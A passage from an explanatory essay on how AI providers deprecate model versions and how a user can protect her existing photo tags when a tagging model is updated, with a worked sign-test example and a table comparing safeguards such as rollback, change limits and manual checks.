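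Companies that sell access to language models let developers choose a fixed version through an API, the interface by which other software sends requests, and keep using it until the company retires it. Under its deprecation policy, OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models, three for specialised variants, and as little as two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal concerns require a faster shutdown. Its schedule sometimes allows less time. For GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, the notice date is 14 October 2026 and the shutdown date is 14 January 2027, three months later. After a shutdown, some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity to keep using a model.

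Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a model is retired. For example, Anthropic gave notice for Claude Opus 4.5 on 23 November 2026 and will retire it on 22 January 2027. Anthropic acknowledges that people who value a specific model have to move to another. It has committed to preserving the weights of old models and hopes to make them available again, but until then requests to a retired model fail. Google permanently deactivates retired models on its cloud service.

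Microsoft lets developers upgrade when a new default version appears, upgrade when the current version expires, or opt out of automatic upgrades. Developers who opt out can use the old model only until its retirement date, after which their requests return errors. Microsoft describes an 18-month life cycle for generally available models and gives users of preview models at least 30 days' notice of a forced upgrade. A post on Microsoft's technical community site recommends manual upgrades with explicit certification for high-risk or regulated uses, and automatic upgrades for low-stakes uses.

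Developers have these options, but people who use the finished product may have fewer. *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 Models in February 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI decided to remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu while keeping it available through the API. GPT-4o then accounted for 0.1% of daily traffic. A group that small has almost no effect on average satisfaction, however strongly its members prefer the old model.

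Old tags are much easier to keep than an old model. A photo service can copy the tags before an update and restore any of them later without running the old model. If a user finds that her passport photo has disappeared from a search, the service can restore that one tag and leave the rest of the update in place. Restoring all the old tags would also undo the update's corrections. Pictures she takes after the update have no old tags to restore, so she would need the old model to search them as before.

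Rollback also requires someone to notice a problem, and asking for consent beforehand requires the user to be able to judge the update, which people in the grid game often could not do.

A limit on the number of changes does not require such judgement. If an update would change 60 of 1,000 tags and the owner allows only 20 changes, her accuracy can rise or fall by at most two percentage points. Changes can add up over successive updates, so the phone should count how many tags differ from a saved set.

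### Checking the changed tags on her own device

The provider cannot see the correct labels because the pictures are private, but the owner can still create them. Software on her phone can list the 60 pictures whose tags would change and ask her which tag is right. If she checks them all, she can accept every correction the new model offers and reject every new error, so she loses no correct tags. At ten seconds a picture, this would take ten minutes.

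Her answers remain useful after the update. The phone can lock the tags she has confirmed and test the next model on those pictures without asking her again. This test set would be biased, since it would contain only pictures on which two models disagreed, but it would show whether the next model makes the same mistakes.

A library of 100,000 pictures with the same disagreement rate would have 6,000 changed tags, and checking them all would take almost 17 hours. She could instead check a random sample to judge the update as a whole. The phone should not show which tag is new, and she should set aside pictures where neither tag is right.

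Suppose she continues until she has 20 pictures on which exactly one tag is right, and the new tag wins on 15. If the two models were equally likely to win, the probability of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would be

2 × [C(20,15) + C(20,16) + … + C(20,20)] / 2²⁰ = 2 × 21,700 / 1,048,576 ≈ 0.04

Here C(20,15) is the number of ways to choose 15 pictures out of 20. This calculation is a two-sided sign test. By the usual 5% standard, the result is evidence that the update raises her accuracy. She has to fix the number of pictures in advance, because stopping as soon as the new model is ahead would make a lucky result more likely.

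The evidence is weaker if she minds new errors more than she values corrections. If she minds them twice as much, the new tag must win more than two thirds of the time for the update to be worthwhile. If it won exactly two thirds of the time, she would still see 15 or more wins out of 20 about 30% of the time. She would need 18 wins out of 20 to be similarly confident in the update.

She may also have to check more than 20 pictures to find 20 usable ones, or about 30 if a third of the changed tags go from one wrong answer to another. Small advantages take far more work to detect. If an update corrects six tags for every four it breaks, she would need about 195 usable pictures to have an 80% chance of a significant result. A library of 1,000 pictures in which the update corrected 6% of all tags and broke 4% would contain only about 100 usable pictures, so she might as well check them all and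 not run a significance test.

By checking a sample, she can estimate the average change in her library, but she will miss most of the broken tags. She may do better to start with the pictures she relies on, such as those of her passport and train tickets, even though she can't use them to judge the rest. Other kinds of data take longer to check. To judge a changed summary of a long contract, for example, she would have to read the contract.

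### The rules compared

The guarantees in this table apply to one user's existing items. Some rules limit her losses whatever the correct labels are, while others only improve her chances.

| Rule | Information needed | Guarantee for one user | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training to keep old successes | Other people's labels | None | Extra training or tuning; the new model may repeat old errors |
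| Personalised penalty | Her own labelled history | None | A separate model for each user; unreliable with short histories |
| Cost-ratio rule | Each model's error rates on other people's labelled items | None | Old errors stay where the evidence for a change is weak |
| Separate thresholds for two groups | Each person's group | None for her alone; her group keeps its share of alerts | Slightly fewer cases caught overall |
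| Keyboard gate | The words she types | The new model must do better on her recent text | A short test can reject a better model |
| Old model for risky requests | A risk signal that suits the task | None | Two models to run; some corrections undone |
| Keep every stored tag | None | No correct tag is lost | Every old error stays |
| Fixed model version | None | The same model until its retirement date | Old errors stay until then, and a forced change follows |
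| Saved tags with rollback | A copy of the old tags and a reason to restore them | She can recover any old tag | A full rollback brings back every old error |
| Limit of k changed tags | The number of changes | At most k correct tags are lost | At most k old errors are corrected |
| Check a random sample of changes | Her labels for the sample | None for any single tag; evidence about her average | Her time; most broken tags stay undiscovered |
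| Check every change | Her label for each changed item | No correct tag is lost if her labels are right | Her time; errors on which both models agree stay |
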